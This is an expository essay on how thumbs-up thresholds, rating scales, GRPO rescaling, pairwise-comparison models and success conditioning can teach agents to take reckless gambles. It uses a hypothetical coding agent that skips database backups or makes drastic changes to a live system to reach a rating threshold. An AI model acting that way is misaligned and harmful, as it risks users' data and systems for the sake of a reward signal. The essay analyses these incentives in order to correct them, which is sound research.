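Many products collect only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If users give a thumbs up whenever the result reaches some threshold, a choice's average rating is the probability that its result reaches that threshold. In *Thresholded Rewards*, McMillen and Veloso (2007) studied this objective in timed games where the margin of victory doesn't matter. They pointed out that maximising the chance of winning can differ from maximising the expected score.

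| Example | Result needed for a thumbs up | Safe choice succeeds | Risky choice succeeds | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP | −10 or better | 100% | 95% | Making the backup |
| BACKUP | 0 | 0% | 95% | Skipping it |
| BOLD FIX | 5 or better | 100% | 80% | The patch |
| BOLD FIX | 8 or better | 0% | 80% | The bold repair |

The agent learns caution if the safe choice always reaches the threshold, and learns to gamble if the safe choice never can. Two of the four thresholds lead to the better choice, but only because of where they happen to lie. With a threshold of −10, for instance, the agent would also learn to accept a certain loss of 9 units to avoid an expected loss of 5. Users who give feedback only to complain about disasters apply a low threshold like this.

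The difference can also be large in longer problems. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) compared policies by their probability of falling short of a target return. When the target was a quarter of the best achievable average return, risk-sensitive policies were up to ten times less likely to fall short than the policy with the best average. An agent trained to reach a low target would therefore have a strong incentive to give up some average return for safety.

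Thresholds can also make an agent cautious at one point in a run and reckless at another. McMillen and Veloso showed that the best policy generally depends on the time remaining and the reward collected so far. McMillen (2007) gives the example of a robot football team that is losing near the end of a match and should attack, since a heavier defeat costs nothing extra. A coding agent that is about to miss its threshold has the same incentive to try a drastic change to a live system. An agent that has already done enough for a thumbs up has a reason to stop, even if a modest risk would improve the work. (Developers also use thresholds to select runs for imitation, which has somewhat different effects.)

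### The average rating and the rating of the average

A rating scale with a floor distorts the average because the rater applies it to each run before anyone averages. A correctly averaged outcome reward averages the true values of the results, so a loss of 100 offsets a hundred savings of 1. If f is the function that converts a result to a rating, averaging the ratings of single runs gives the mean of f, whereas averaging the results first and then rating them gives f of the mean.

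*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which the best action depends on whether utility is calculated from the average results or for each run and then averaged. An agent pursues two objectives, and the user's utility is the product of the two amounts achieved. The risky action yields either 3 of the first and 0 of the second or 0 of the first and 3 of the second, with equal probability. The safe action always yields 1 of each. The risky action averages 1.5 of each objective, so utility calculated from the averages is 2.25, against 1 for the safe action. But one of the amounts is zero in every run of the risky action, so when utility is calculated for each run, it averages 0 and the safe action has the higher average.

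Either order can be appropriate, and the two give the same answer if f is linear. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a company that processes large numbers of videos every day, and cares about average power use and speed, with a patient who will undergo a treatment only once and so has good reason to care about the utility of that single outcome. A curved f is therefore not always a mistake, since it may reflect how much a bad result hurts the user. But in BACKUP and BOLD FIX, the units already measure value to the user. The 100 includes whatever makes losing the database especially painful, so any further curve in the ratings is a distortion.

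Rating the average result of many runs corrects the distortion caused by the rating floor in BACKUP. Skipping the backup loses an average of 5 units per run, which is well within a scale that goes down to −10, so a rater who saw that average would give skipping −5 and the backup −1. Batches of three runs are enough to put the backup ahead. If the rater sees the average result of a batch in which every run skipped the backup, skipping gets an average rating of −0.98 with two runs per batch, −1.43 with three and −4.0 with ten. These figures assume that the rater averages correctly, but a real rater might remember only the disaster or overlook it among the successes.

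Collecting more ratings of single runs would not help. A thousand raters who share the same scale will all give the lost database −10. Rating 10,000 runs instead of 100 brings the average for skipping closer to −0.5, which makes the wrong ranking more certain. A reward model fitted to the ratings can smooth out their noise, but it reproduces their curvature. Even a developer who knows about the floor can't recover the true losses from the ratings alone, because a −10 could stand for a loss of 10 or of 100.

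### Rescaling by the training algorithm

An algorithm can distort ratings by rescaling them, even if the ratings are linear in true value. GRPO, a widely used method for training language models, generates a group of attempts at each task. In its original form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction is harmless, as explained above, but the division gives groups different weights depending on how spread out their rewards happen to be.

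This is why GRPO failed in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. In a simulation with known probabilities, it pushed estimates to 1% for anything less likely than not and to 99% for anything more likely than not. With the gene data, its estimates were off by an average of 29 percentage points. Removing the division reduced the error to about 4 points, in line with the other algorithms. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a related problem with noisy reward models. When the attempts in a group are almost equally good, dividing by their small spread magnifies differences that are mostly noise. Performance improved when the division was removed.

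Dividing by the standard deviation is enough to reverse what the agent learns in BACKUP. Suppose each group has eight runs, four that skip the backup and four that make it, all scored at their true value. In 81% of such groups nothing goes wrong, so the runs that skipped score 0 and the others score −1. The standard deviation is 0.5, and each run that skipped gets +1 after rescaling. If one run loses the database, the standard deviation is 33, and the four runs that skipped get an average of only −0.36. Over all groups, the rescaled score for skipping averages +0.74, so training makes skipping more likely, whereas without the division the average is −2 and training makes it less likely.

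Gao and colleagues note that when a group has only two runs, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Training then depends on which run scored higher but not on the size of the gap, as if a rater had simply picked the better one.

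## What does it learn when raters compare two runs?

Raters who compare two runs usually record only which one was better. In BACKUP, skipping the backup wins 19 times out of 20, and losing the database counts as only one defeat. An agent can therefore learn to skip the backup even if every rater would hate to lose the database. Whether it does depends on what the raters compare (results or decisions) and what the training algorithm scores (actions or results).

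### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning needs numbers, so developers have to convert choices into scores. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every run a score and assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This S-shaped curve is called the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula can also be inverted, so if A wins a share p of many comparisons with B, A's lead is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

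The formula leaves open what a run's score consists of. Christiano and colleagues, like most developers since, assumed that it is the partial return, the sum of the rewards in the stretch of behaviour that the rater sees. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, objected that a rater of this kind would approve of buying a lottery ticket whenever the ticket happened to win. They proposed that raters compare regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available:

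partial return = sum over steps of the reward received

regret = sum over steps of [V*(state) − Q*(state, action)]

V* is the expected return from a state if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Q* is the expected return if it first takes the given action and then acts as well as possible. The best action has no regret, however it turns out. In the regret model, the probability that a rater prefers run A to run B is the logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

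A third measure lies between these two. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, call it the change in expected return. It adds the partial return to the value of the state where the run ended and subtracts the value of the state where it began. This measure takes the agent's prospects into account, but luck also affects it.

| Run of BACKUP | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
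|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the backup | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skips it, nothing goes wrong | 0 | +1 | 4 |
| Skips it, loses the database | −100 | −99 | 4 |

The outcome weight λ is 1 for a rater who compares partial returns and 0 for one who compares regret. The two runs that skipped the backup have the same value only in the regret column.

### The same comparisons for a good gamble and a bad one

Knox and colleagues proved (Theorem 3.2) that comparisons of partial return can leave the best policy undetermined, even with unlimited data from noiseless raters, who always pick the run with the higher partial return. One of their proofs uses a single choice between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky action, which gives either r_win or −10 with equal probability. The risky action averages (r_win − 10) / 2, so it is better only if r_win is above 10.

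| r_win | Average of the risky action | Best action | Noiseless raters' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.5 | Safe | Win, safe, loss |
| 11 | +0.5 | Risky | Win, safe, loss |

In both cases, raters prefer a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss, as they would for any positive r_win. If the true r_win is 11, a reward function that sets it to 9 still fits every comparison, and an agent trained on it will refuse a gamble that it should take. Adding more raters would not fix this, because they would give the same ranking.

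The ranking is an ordinal scale, like the places in a race, which show who came first but not by how much. A cardinal scale also shows the relative sizes of the gaps. An ordinal scale is enough when each action has one certain result, because the agent can choose the action whose result ranks highest. When an action can turn out in several ways, the agent has to weigh gains in some runs against losses in others, so it needs to know their relative sizes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test of whether data are good enough for a purpose. Data pass if all the reward functions that fit them lead to the same best policy, because then it doesn't matter which one the algorithm learns. The ranking fails here because the reward functions with wins of 9 and 11 both fit it but lead to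 different policies.

Raters who compare regret don't cause this problem. If r_win is 11, they rate the winning and losing gambles as equal and prefer both to the safe action. If it is 9, they prefer the safe action to both. A single comparison between either gamble and the safe action therefore reveals the best action. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons of regret always identify the best policies. But raters can only compare regret if they know the odds and whether a win is worth more than 10, so they have to work out the best action themselves. Comparing the change in expected return doesn't help, because it ranks the three results just as partial return does.

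The theorem shows only that the problem exists in some environments. Comparisons of longer runs can reveal how bad an outcome is, even when the rater is noiseless. A rater who prefers a run with 50 small delays to a run that loses a database has shown that the loss is worse than 50 delays. In BACKUP, the backup is the right choice if the loss is worse than 20 delays. But the data would have to include such comparisons, and two runs of the same short task will not provide them.

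### A test in small grid worlds

Knox and colleagues also tested the two models in simulation, on 5 × 5 grids where each move subtracted 1 point. One cell ended the run with a safe 50 points. Between one and seven risky cells ended it with either a win or a loss, with equal probability. They varied the sizes of the win and the loss across four conditions, with ten grids in each. For every grid, they generated 3,000 comparisons between clips of three random moves, learned a reward function from them and computed the best policy for that function.

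Each model learned from comparisons that followed its own assumptions. The test therefore shows what an algorithm could learn from raters who behaved exactly as it expects, and says nothing about which model describes people better. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour on every grid. These are the results for partial return:

| Win / loss | Average of the gamble | Better choice (safe cell pays 50) | Near-optimal, noiseless raters | Near-optimal, noisy raters |
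|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −50 | −24.5 | Safe cell | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 / −50 | 475 | Gamble | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 / −1 | 49.5 | Almost equal | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 / −1,000 | −450 | Safe cell | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Two of the conditions were easy. With a win of 1, even a lucky gamble is worth less than the safe cell, so the ranking alone is enough. When the gamble pays 100 or −1, the two options differ by only half a point on average, so an agent does well with either. In the other two conditions the sizes of the payoffs mattered, and noiseless comparisons failed both when the gamble was worth far more than the safe cell and when it was worth far less. Losing the payoff sizes therefore doesn't push an agent consistently towards gambling or caution.

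These two conditions produce the same ranking of all possible clips, so always gambling would have succeeded in one and never gambling in the other. Oddly, the noiseless comparisons led to failure in both. An agent that headed for whichever special cell was closer would fail in both, but the published success rates don't show where the agents went.

The noisy raters followed the logistic formula, so they sometimes picked the worse clip. This noise appears to have fixed one of the two failures, but it probably didn't teach the agents how large the loss was. In these conditions, any two clips with different endings differed by at least 47 points. With a gap that large, the formula predicts a wrong choice less than once in 10²⁰ comparisons, so the noisy raters were effectively noiseless for large wins and losses. An agent that always went to the safe cell would have produced exactly the pattern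 in the last column. The success with a loss of 1,000 therefore probably reflects caution that happened to be right, although Knox and colleagues don't discuss this.

### What noise can and cannot repair

If raters make more mistakes when two results are close in value, the share of comparisons that the better result wins can in principle show how much better it is. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) uses this in an algorithm for environments that involve chance. The algorithm asks several evaluators to compare the same pair of clips and inverts the logistic formula to turn the share of votes into a difference in return. It then adjusts the policy in proportion to that difference, without a separate reward model. In robot simulations and the fine-tuning of a language model, it beat three other comparison-based methods in most settings, and its advantage grew with the length of the task.

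Large gaps are difficult to measure this way, and if raters are noisy enough to make them measurable, small gaps become hard to detect. A nine-to-one split among ten raters implies a gap of 2.2, and a 99-to-one split among a hundred implies 4.6. If they all agree, the formula gives no finite answer. In BACKUP, suppose that raters prefer the faster run 73% of the time when the only difference is a delay of 1 unit. The same raters would then prefer the lost database to the backup about once in 10⁴³ comparisons, which is too rare to measure how bad they think the loss is. Raters 20 times less sensitive would make that mistake once in 142 comparisons, which is measurable. But they would prefer the slightly faster run only 51.2% of the time, and the developer would need about 6,400 comparisons to distinguish that from a coin toss.

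People's mistakes may not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version in both cases, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally important. How often people agree depends on how easy the difference is to see as well as on how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers, so the share of people who prefer each answer can't be calculated.

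They also proved that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always find the language model its developer would most prefer. Their proof concerns trade-offs between improvements on different prompts, but the same arithmetic applies when an agent trades off the possible results of one action. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also concludes that comparisons can't identify the best option exactly, and describes work on how much value a policy may lose when it is learned from comparisons.

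As an alternative, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Each judgement took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. However, the payments were hypothetical and the answers involved no luck. The clients in Tilburg paid real money and still hardly distinguished large losses from small ones, so asking for amounts may not show how large a disaster was.

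### Scores for actions

What an agent learns from these comparisons also depends on whether the score is assigned to the action or to its result. The action gets the score if the reward model sees what the agent did but not how it turned out. The same happens with methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is popular for language models. These methods can make an action more or less likely, but they can't make the network more reliable, so they credit a lucky win to the action. Assmus and colleagues note that DPO was designed for single decisions and extends only to environments where the result of each action is certain.

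Suppose noiseless raters compare the results of BACKUP. Skipping the backup wins 95% of its comparisons with making it, so its learned lead is ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. The lead would be the same whether losing the database destroyed 2 units of value or 2 million. *Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF* (2023) proves that when something the model can't see influences the raters' choices, Bradley–Terry learning ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to how often an option beats the alternatives. The theorem applies to BACKUP if the model sees only the action, because luck is then a hidden influence.

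In BOLD FIX, the bold repair wins 80% of comparisons and gets a lead of 1.4, which is the correct preference. Both examples now favour the gamble because both gambles usually win. An inspection that uses 1 unit of time and finds a fault worth 100 in 5% of runs would gain 4 units on average. But it would lose 95% of its comparisons with doing nothing, so the agent would learn to avoid it. This kind of training favours small, frequent advantages, even when they come with rare disasters, and gives up rare large gains.

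The outcome weight λ can reverse the learned policy when raters compare runs, whereas it added only noise with straight-line scores. If nothing goes wrong, a rater who judges decision quality correctly gives a run that skipped the backup −5(1 − λ). This is better than the backup's −1 only if λ is above 0.8, and below that the backup wins every comparison. The bold repair in BOLD FIX wins most comparisons for any λ.

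Inconsistent raters can also do less harm than consistent ones. If raters never prefer a run that lost the database, skipping the backup wins more than half the comparisons only if they pick the slightly faster run more than 52.6% of the time when the database survives. As with scores, raters who don't notice the delay would teach the agent to make the backup.

Giving scores to actions works well when raters compare decisions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, found that if an algorithm assumes raters compare partial return when they really compare regret, it learns an approximation of the advantage, which is Q* minus V*, or regret with the sign reversed. An agent that always picks the action with the highest exact advantage behaves optimally. Using the exact advantage as a reward also preserves the best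 policies, although errors in the learned approximation can do harm. They argue that the usual fine-tuning of language models can be seen this way, which would help explain why it works even if partial return describes raters poorly. This argument doesn't apply to raters who compare lucky and unlucky results.

### Scores for results

If a reward model's input includes how each run ended, it can score a lost database separately from an uneventful run. Reinforcement learning then averages the scores over many runs, as it would with ratings. Let a be the learned gap between an uneventful run without a backup and a run with one, and let b be the learned gap between a run with a backup and a lost database. Making a backup scores higher on average if 0.05 × b is greater than 0.95 × a, or b > 19a. The true ratio of b to a is 99, so an accurate reward model would lead to the right policy with plenty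 of room for error.

Noiseless comparisons show only that both gaps are positive, and in practice the rare loss may look smaller than the delay. Suppose a developer compares 2,000 runs that skipped the backup with runs that made it. The 1,900 uneventful runs win all their comparisons, and the 100 runs that lost the database lose all theirs. Bradley–Terry would make both gaps infinite, so the developer has to limit them. One common correction adds half a win to each side, which gives a gap of 8.2 for the uneventful runs (a) and 5.3 for the runs that lost the database (b). The loss of 100 units gets the smaller gap because the data contain fewer examples of it. Skipping the backup then scores about 7.6 higher on average than making it, so the agent learns to skip.

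Showing the reward model the result is therefore not enough if the model has no evidence of how bad that result was. A model that has learned from other tasks that a lost database is far worse than a short delay could still get BACKUP right. The condition is easier to meet in BOLD FIX, where the bold repair scores higher as long as the gap between the patch and a failure is less than four times the gap between a success and the patch. The true ratio is 1.5, and equal gaps would also lead to the right choice.

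### Comparing odds instead of results

Raters could also compare actions by their possible results and the probability of each. They would then choose between a certain loss of 1 and a 5% chance of losing 100 before the outcome was known. Decision theorists call such distributions lotteries, and Skalse and colleagues included comparisons between them in their analysis of reward learning. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023), Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup built a general framework on these comparisons, in which the goal is a set of preferences between distributions over runs.

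The mathematics comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Colaço Carr and colleagues restate. If preferences between lotteries satisfy certain consistency conditions, a reward function can represent them on a cardinal scale, where the total reward for each run is fixed except for the choice of zero point and unit. For example, a rater who is indifferent between losing 1 for certain and a 1% chance of losing 100 has shown that the larger loss is 100 times as bad. One of the conditions requires that such a point of indifference exists. Someone who considers any chance of a particular disaster unacceptable violates it, and no reward function can then express the preference exactly, although a best policy may still exist. Choices between lotteries also depend on the raters' own attitudes to risk, which *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung,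 Wu and colleagues, 2026) models separately from what the raters value.

An unfinished run is also a lottery, because the rater has to imagine what might happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that raters compare runs by their bootstrapped return, which is the reward so far plus the rater's estimate of the reward still to come. Under their assumptions, preferences between unfinished runs determine preferences between lotteries. If a clip of BACKUP stopped just after the agent skipped the backup, a rater who knew the odds would value it at −5. If the clip continued to the end, its bootstrapped return would be the actual result, including the effect of luck.

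Marklund and Van Roy's main objection to the regret model is that it relies on raters having correct beliefs. In their example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. A rater who wrongly thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right will prefer a move to the left, and the regret model will assign value to the left edge itself. Similarly, a rater who underestimates the risk in BACKUP may see no regret in skipping the backup. The bootstrapped model can separate what the rater wants from what the rater expects, so an agent with the true odds could still make the backup. Assmus and colleagues' algorithm similarly assumes that raters estimate how the policy on screen would continue, which they consider easier than knowing the best possible policy.

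### What people appear to compare

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who had first learned how to steer a delivery van around a grid and how many dollars each event was worth. The regret model predicted their choices with an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. When data were scarce, reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with partial return.

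This is evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but it doesn't show that they ignore luck. The van always went where the driver steered it, and in a task without chance, regret and the change in expected return give identical predictions. The participants may have been judging either the driver's decisions or where the van ended up.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added chance to the same kind of grid, using tunnels that moved the van to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel was a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, but either could turn out well or badly. In the group of ten people who were simply asked which path they preferred, the change in expected return matched 67.8% of choices and regret matched 65.9%. These add up to 133.7%, so at least a third of the choices fitted both models and couldn't help distinguish them. The group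 was too small and the difference too slight to show whether raters mainly compare decisions or results when luck is involved.

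## What happens when the agent imitates only the runs that went well?

Developers can also use ratings as a filter. In a method called success conditioning, they collect many runs, keep the ones that ended well and train the agent to imitate the actions in them. The method is simple because it needs only good examples, not an estimate of any action's expected return. But a gamble that happened to succeed can pass the filter as easily as a sound decision.

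*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that several methods share the principle of imitating successful runs. In one, common for language models, developers sample many answers, discard the poor ones and fine-tune the model on the rest. In another, the model learns from both good and bad runs, with each run's return as an extra input. The user then specifies a high return, and the model produces the actions that went with such returns in the data. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer of 2021. With enough data, specifying a return of 10 amounts to imitating only the runs that returned 10. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on human preferences as a large-scale form of conditioning on preferred outcomes.

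Bayes' rule gives the policy that results from perfect imitation of the successful runs. In any given state,

new probability of an action = old probability × P(success, given the action) / P(success)

Actions that succeed more often than average become more common. It makes no difference how good a success was or how bad a failure was, so the effect on risk depends on what the developer counts as success.

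### Lucky gambles among the good examples

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, gave an early demonstration with a choice between three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The data come from a policy that picks each action equally often. If a developer keeps only the runs that earned 1, the set contains one lucky gamble for every two safe choices. The imitating policy therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

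1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17

although it could have earned 1 every time. More data would not help, because the filter removes every run in which the gamble lost.

Imitation improved on the random policy, which averaged less than −0.5. If the developer collected new runs from the improved policy and filtered them again, the gamble's share would fall from a third to a fifth, and to 3% after five rounds. So the −0.17 result shows that one round of imitation can leave a bad gamble in place, but it doesn't show that imitation favours gambling.

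Imitation favours gambling when only a gamble can reach the target. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, give the example of a choice between a sure reward of 10 and a 1% chance of 100. A model asked for 100 always gambles and averages 1, and further rounds of training would not correct this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that in a stochastic environment, asking for a high return selects actions that could produce very high returns rather than actions with a high average return.

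Paster and colleagues also tested two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. The agent could win for certain by playing well to the end, or it could try to stack four pieces in that column and hope the opponent didn't block them. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appeared at random and the agent had to build a tile worth 128. The table gives the best average return of each method, where 1 is the maximum.

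| Task | Decision Transformer (asks for a return) | CQL (estimates expected returns) | ESPER (Paster and colleagues' method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 is doubtful because elsewhere in the same paper the Decision Transformer scores no more than 0.2 in Connect Four, equivalent to a 60% win rate. A version with a simpler network scores 0.24. In 2048, the Decision Transformer performs no better with all 5 million steps of data than with 5% of them.

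### Goals that don't depend on luck

Paster and colleagues proved that such a policy can reliably reach a goal if and only if knowing that a run reached the goal adds nothing to what the run's earlier history reveals about the chance outcome at any step. The goal "take the gamble" passes this test, but "win the gamble" fails because the gamble came out well in every run that reached that goal. Yang and colleagues used a counterexample to expose an error in the first version of the proof. The corrected theorem applies to policies that remember the whole run so far.

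ESPER uses this result by replacing each run's return with the average return of similar runs. One network sorts the runs into clusters. Training penalises this network whenever a run's cluster helps a second network predict what the environment will do next, so the clusters come to reflect the agent's behaviour and not its luck. The policy then learns from each cluster's average return. In BACKUP, ideal clusters would give every run that skipped the backup a value of −5, whether or not the database survived.

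The method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can vary with the clustering and training settings. Yang and colleagues add that it doesn't account for randomness in the rewards, and that it can blend two very different behaviours that have the same average. They train a summary of each run's future that carries no information about chance, then pick the summary with the highest expected return. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) describes a third correction, which adds a critic to training so that the policy favours actions with predicted returns above those in the data.

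### Why true success is a safe filter

Russo's analysis is more favourable to success conditioning. He proved that when each run either succeeds or fails, and the developer wants the agent to succeed as often as possible, exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, even in a stochastic environment. The method can fail only by barely changing the policy.

His example has two actions, which succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the agent starts by choosing each half the time. Because these probabilities are so close, a run's success gives almost no information about which action the agent took. By Bayes' rule, after imitating only the successful runs, the agent chooses the first action with probability 0.495 and the second with probability 0.505. Its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy.

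For a single decision like this, Russo's result makes three quantities exactly equal: the relative improvement in the success rate, the size of the change in the policy (measured by a statistic called the chi-squared divergence) and what he calls action-influence:

action-influence = (standard deviation of success rates across actions / average success rate)²

In the example, each is 0.0001. The same equality holds at every state of a longer task if "improvement" means the gain from changing the choice at that state and following the old policy afterwards. A developer can therefore estimate the benefit of a round of training by comparing the old and new policies, without collecting or rating new runs.

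Russo left open what happens when developers repeat the procedure. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that under fairly general conditions the repeated procedure converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes took. Convergence can be slow. In the two-action example, the better action would take 230 rounds to reach a 99% share, even if the success rates were known exactly. For tasks with many steps, Brun and Sun's upper bound on the number of rounds can be far larger, although typical tasks may need fewer.

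Success conditioning is also closely related to training on scores. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, changes the policy in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Russo showed that if a developer takes one small imitation step and then collects fresh runs,

imitation step = (1 / success rate) × REINFORCE step

where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The two steps point in the same direction. A threshold that favours gambling when users give a thumbs up or thumbs down will therefore also favour it when the developer imitates the runs with a thumbs up. The methods separate if the developer takes many steps on one batch of runs, because imitation then moves towards the fixed policy that Bayes' rule gives for that batch. Reusing a batch can save money, since collecting and labelling runs often costs far more than additional training on them.

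### Three filters for BACKUP and BOLD FIX

Most tasks have graded results, so someone has to decide which runs count as successes. Russo gives an unbiased way to do this. The developer rescales the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each run a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. A run with a rescaled return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success. The expected success rate therefore equals the average rescaled return, so improving it also improves the expected return.

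In BACKUP, the worst result is −100 and the best is 0. An uneventful run without a backup always counts as a success, a run with a backup does so 99% of the time, and a lost database never does. Skipping the backup therefore succeeds 95% of the time, and making it 99% of the time. Suppose the agent starts with an even mix of the two choices in each example. After one round of imitation, it chooses as follows:

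| Runs kept | Makes the backup | Attempts the bold repair |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with the best possible result | 0% | 100% |
| All except lost databases and failed repairs | 51.3% | 44.4% |
| Russo's unbiased label | 51.0% | 57.1% |

If the developer keeps only the runs of BACKUP with the best outcomes, every remaining run skipped the backup, and the agent learns to skip it every time. Brun and Sun's result implies that further rounds could not reverse this, even with a better filter, because the agent would no longer produce any runs that include a backup. The developer would have to add examples of such runs from another source.

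Keeping only the runs that had no data loss raises the backup's share to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.475), or 51.3%. This is the right direction, but its share would take 90 rounds to reach 99%. In BOLD FIX, the same kind of filter moves the agent in the wrong direction, because the patch never fails. Only the unbiased label favours the better choice in both examples.

The unbiased label also works poorly when rare disasters are possible. The scale must be wide enough to include the worst possible result, which squeezes ordinary differences together. If BACKUP's scale had to extend to −1,000 because some other mistake could score that low, one round would raise the backup's share only to 50.1%. The label also requires the true values of the results, so any curvature in the ratings would bias it.

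Developers often keep a fixed share of the best runs instead of setting a threshold. In 1,000 runs of BACKUP with an even mix, about 475 skip the backup without incident, 25 skip it and lose the database, and 500 make it. If the developer ranks the runs by their true results, the best 47% all skipped the backup. Imitation favours the backup only if the developer keeps more than 95% of the runs. A strict filter is therefore the dangerous choice here, although it might seem to select better examples.

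As with comparisons, the result reverses if the rater judges decision quality correctly and the outcome weight λ is below 0.8. The best 10% of runs then all include a backup, and the agent learns to make one every time. If raters look only at results but don't notice the small delay, all 975 runs without data loss tie for first place. On average, 51.3% of the runs in a random selection from them include a backup.

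### Moderate and extreme thresholds

A threshold can also speed up learning. Russo illustrates both effects with 100 actions, which he calls arms. Each gives a random reward between 0 and 1. One arm's rewards follow a Beta(18, 2) distribution, so they average 0.9 and are usually close to that. The other 99 arms average 0.5, but their Beta distributions are U-shaped, with most rewards close to 0 or 1. The agent starts by choosing every arm equally often.

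The figures below were calculated for this set-up, simplified so that all 99 ordinary arms have the distribution in the middle of Russo's range, Beta(0.5, 0.5).

| What counts as success | Special arm succeeds | Ordinary arm succeeds | Special arm's share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased label | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Payment above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Payment above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

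The special arm starts with a share of 1%. A threshold of 0.8 helps it more than the unbiased label does, because it almost always pays more than 0.8 and the ordinary arms usually don't. A threshold of 0.99 helps it less than the unbiased label does, because it pays reliably well but seldom close to the maximum, while the volatile arms often pay nearly 1 or nearly nothing. Imitation then favors the volatile arms and lowers the average payment.

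Russo's formula for this trade-off compares the gain from a threshold, or any other substitute for true success, with the gain from the unbiased label. Gain here means the improvement in expected return from changing one choice:

gain with the substitute / gain with the unbiased label = √(ratio of their action-influences) × correlation

The correlation measures how well the substitute's ranking of the actions, including the sizes of the gaps, agrees with their true values. A negative correlation turns the gain into a loss. With two actions whose success rates differ, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. For the filter that keeps only the cheapest runs of BACKUP, it is −1 and the ratio is −48.5. This filter lowers the average return from −3 to −5, while the unbiased label raises it only to −2.96. But the share of runs that count as successes under the filter doubles, from 47.5% to 95%. A developer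 who watched only that share, or only the size of the policy change, would think the training had gone very well.

A driving experiment shows how the target return alone can make an agent reckless or timid. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a car following another, which braked hard at the last moment in half of the runs and sped up in the other half. The follower could not tell in advance which would happen. It earned reward for distance and lost 100 for a crash. With the target set to the highest return in the data, a Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked and averaged 28.5. With the target set to the average return of the best driver in the data, it never crashed, but it did not take full advantage of the clear road when the leading car sped up. It averaged 68.9, compared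 with 78.6 for that driver. With a target tuned by hand, it averaged 73.4.

The effect was less clear in a more realistic simulator. A model asked for the highest return succeeded on 92.0% of routes in an unfamiliar town, compared with 95.3% for a model that imitated all the runs, but the first figure varied by about 7 points between training runs. On harder routes, the model asked for the highest return had the better average driving score. The harm from an ambitious target therefore depends on how often luck produced the best returns in the data.

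### Why text alone is a special case

Language models that only write text avoid the problem of lucky transitions. As Russo explains, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is always the same text with that token added. A model that repeats the tokens of a successful answer will therefore succeed again on the same question. This is true even if flawed reasoning happened to reach the right result, though that reasoning may fail on another question.

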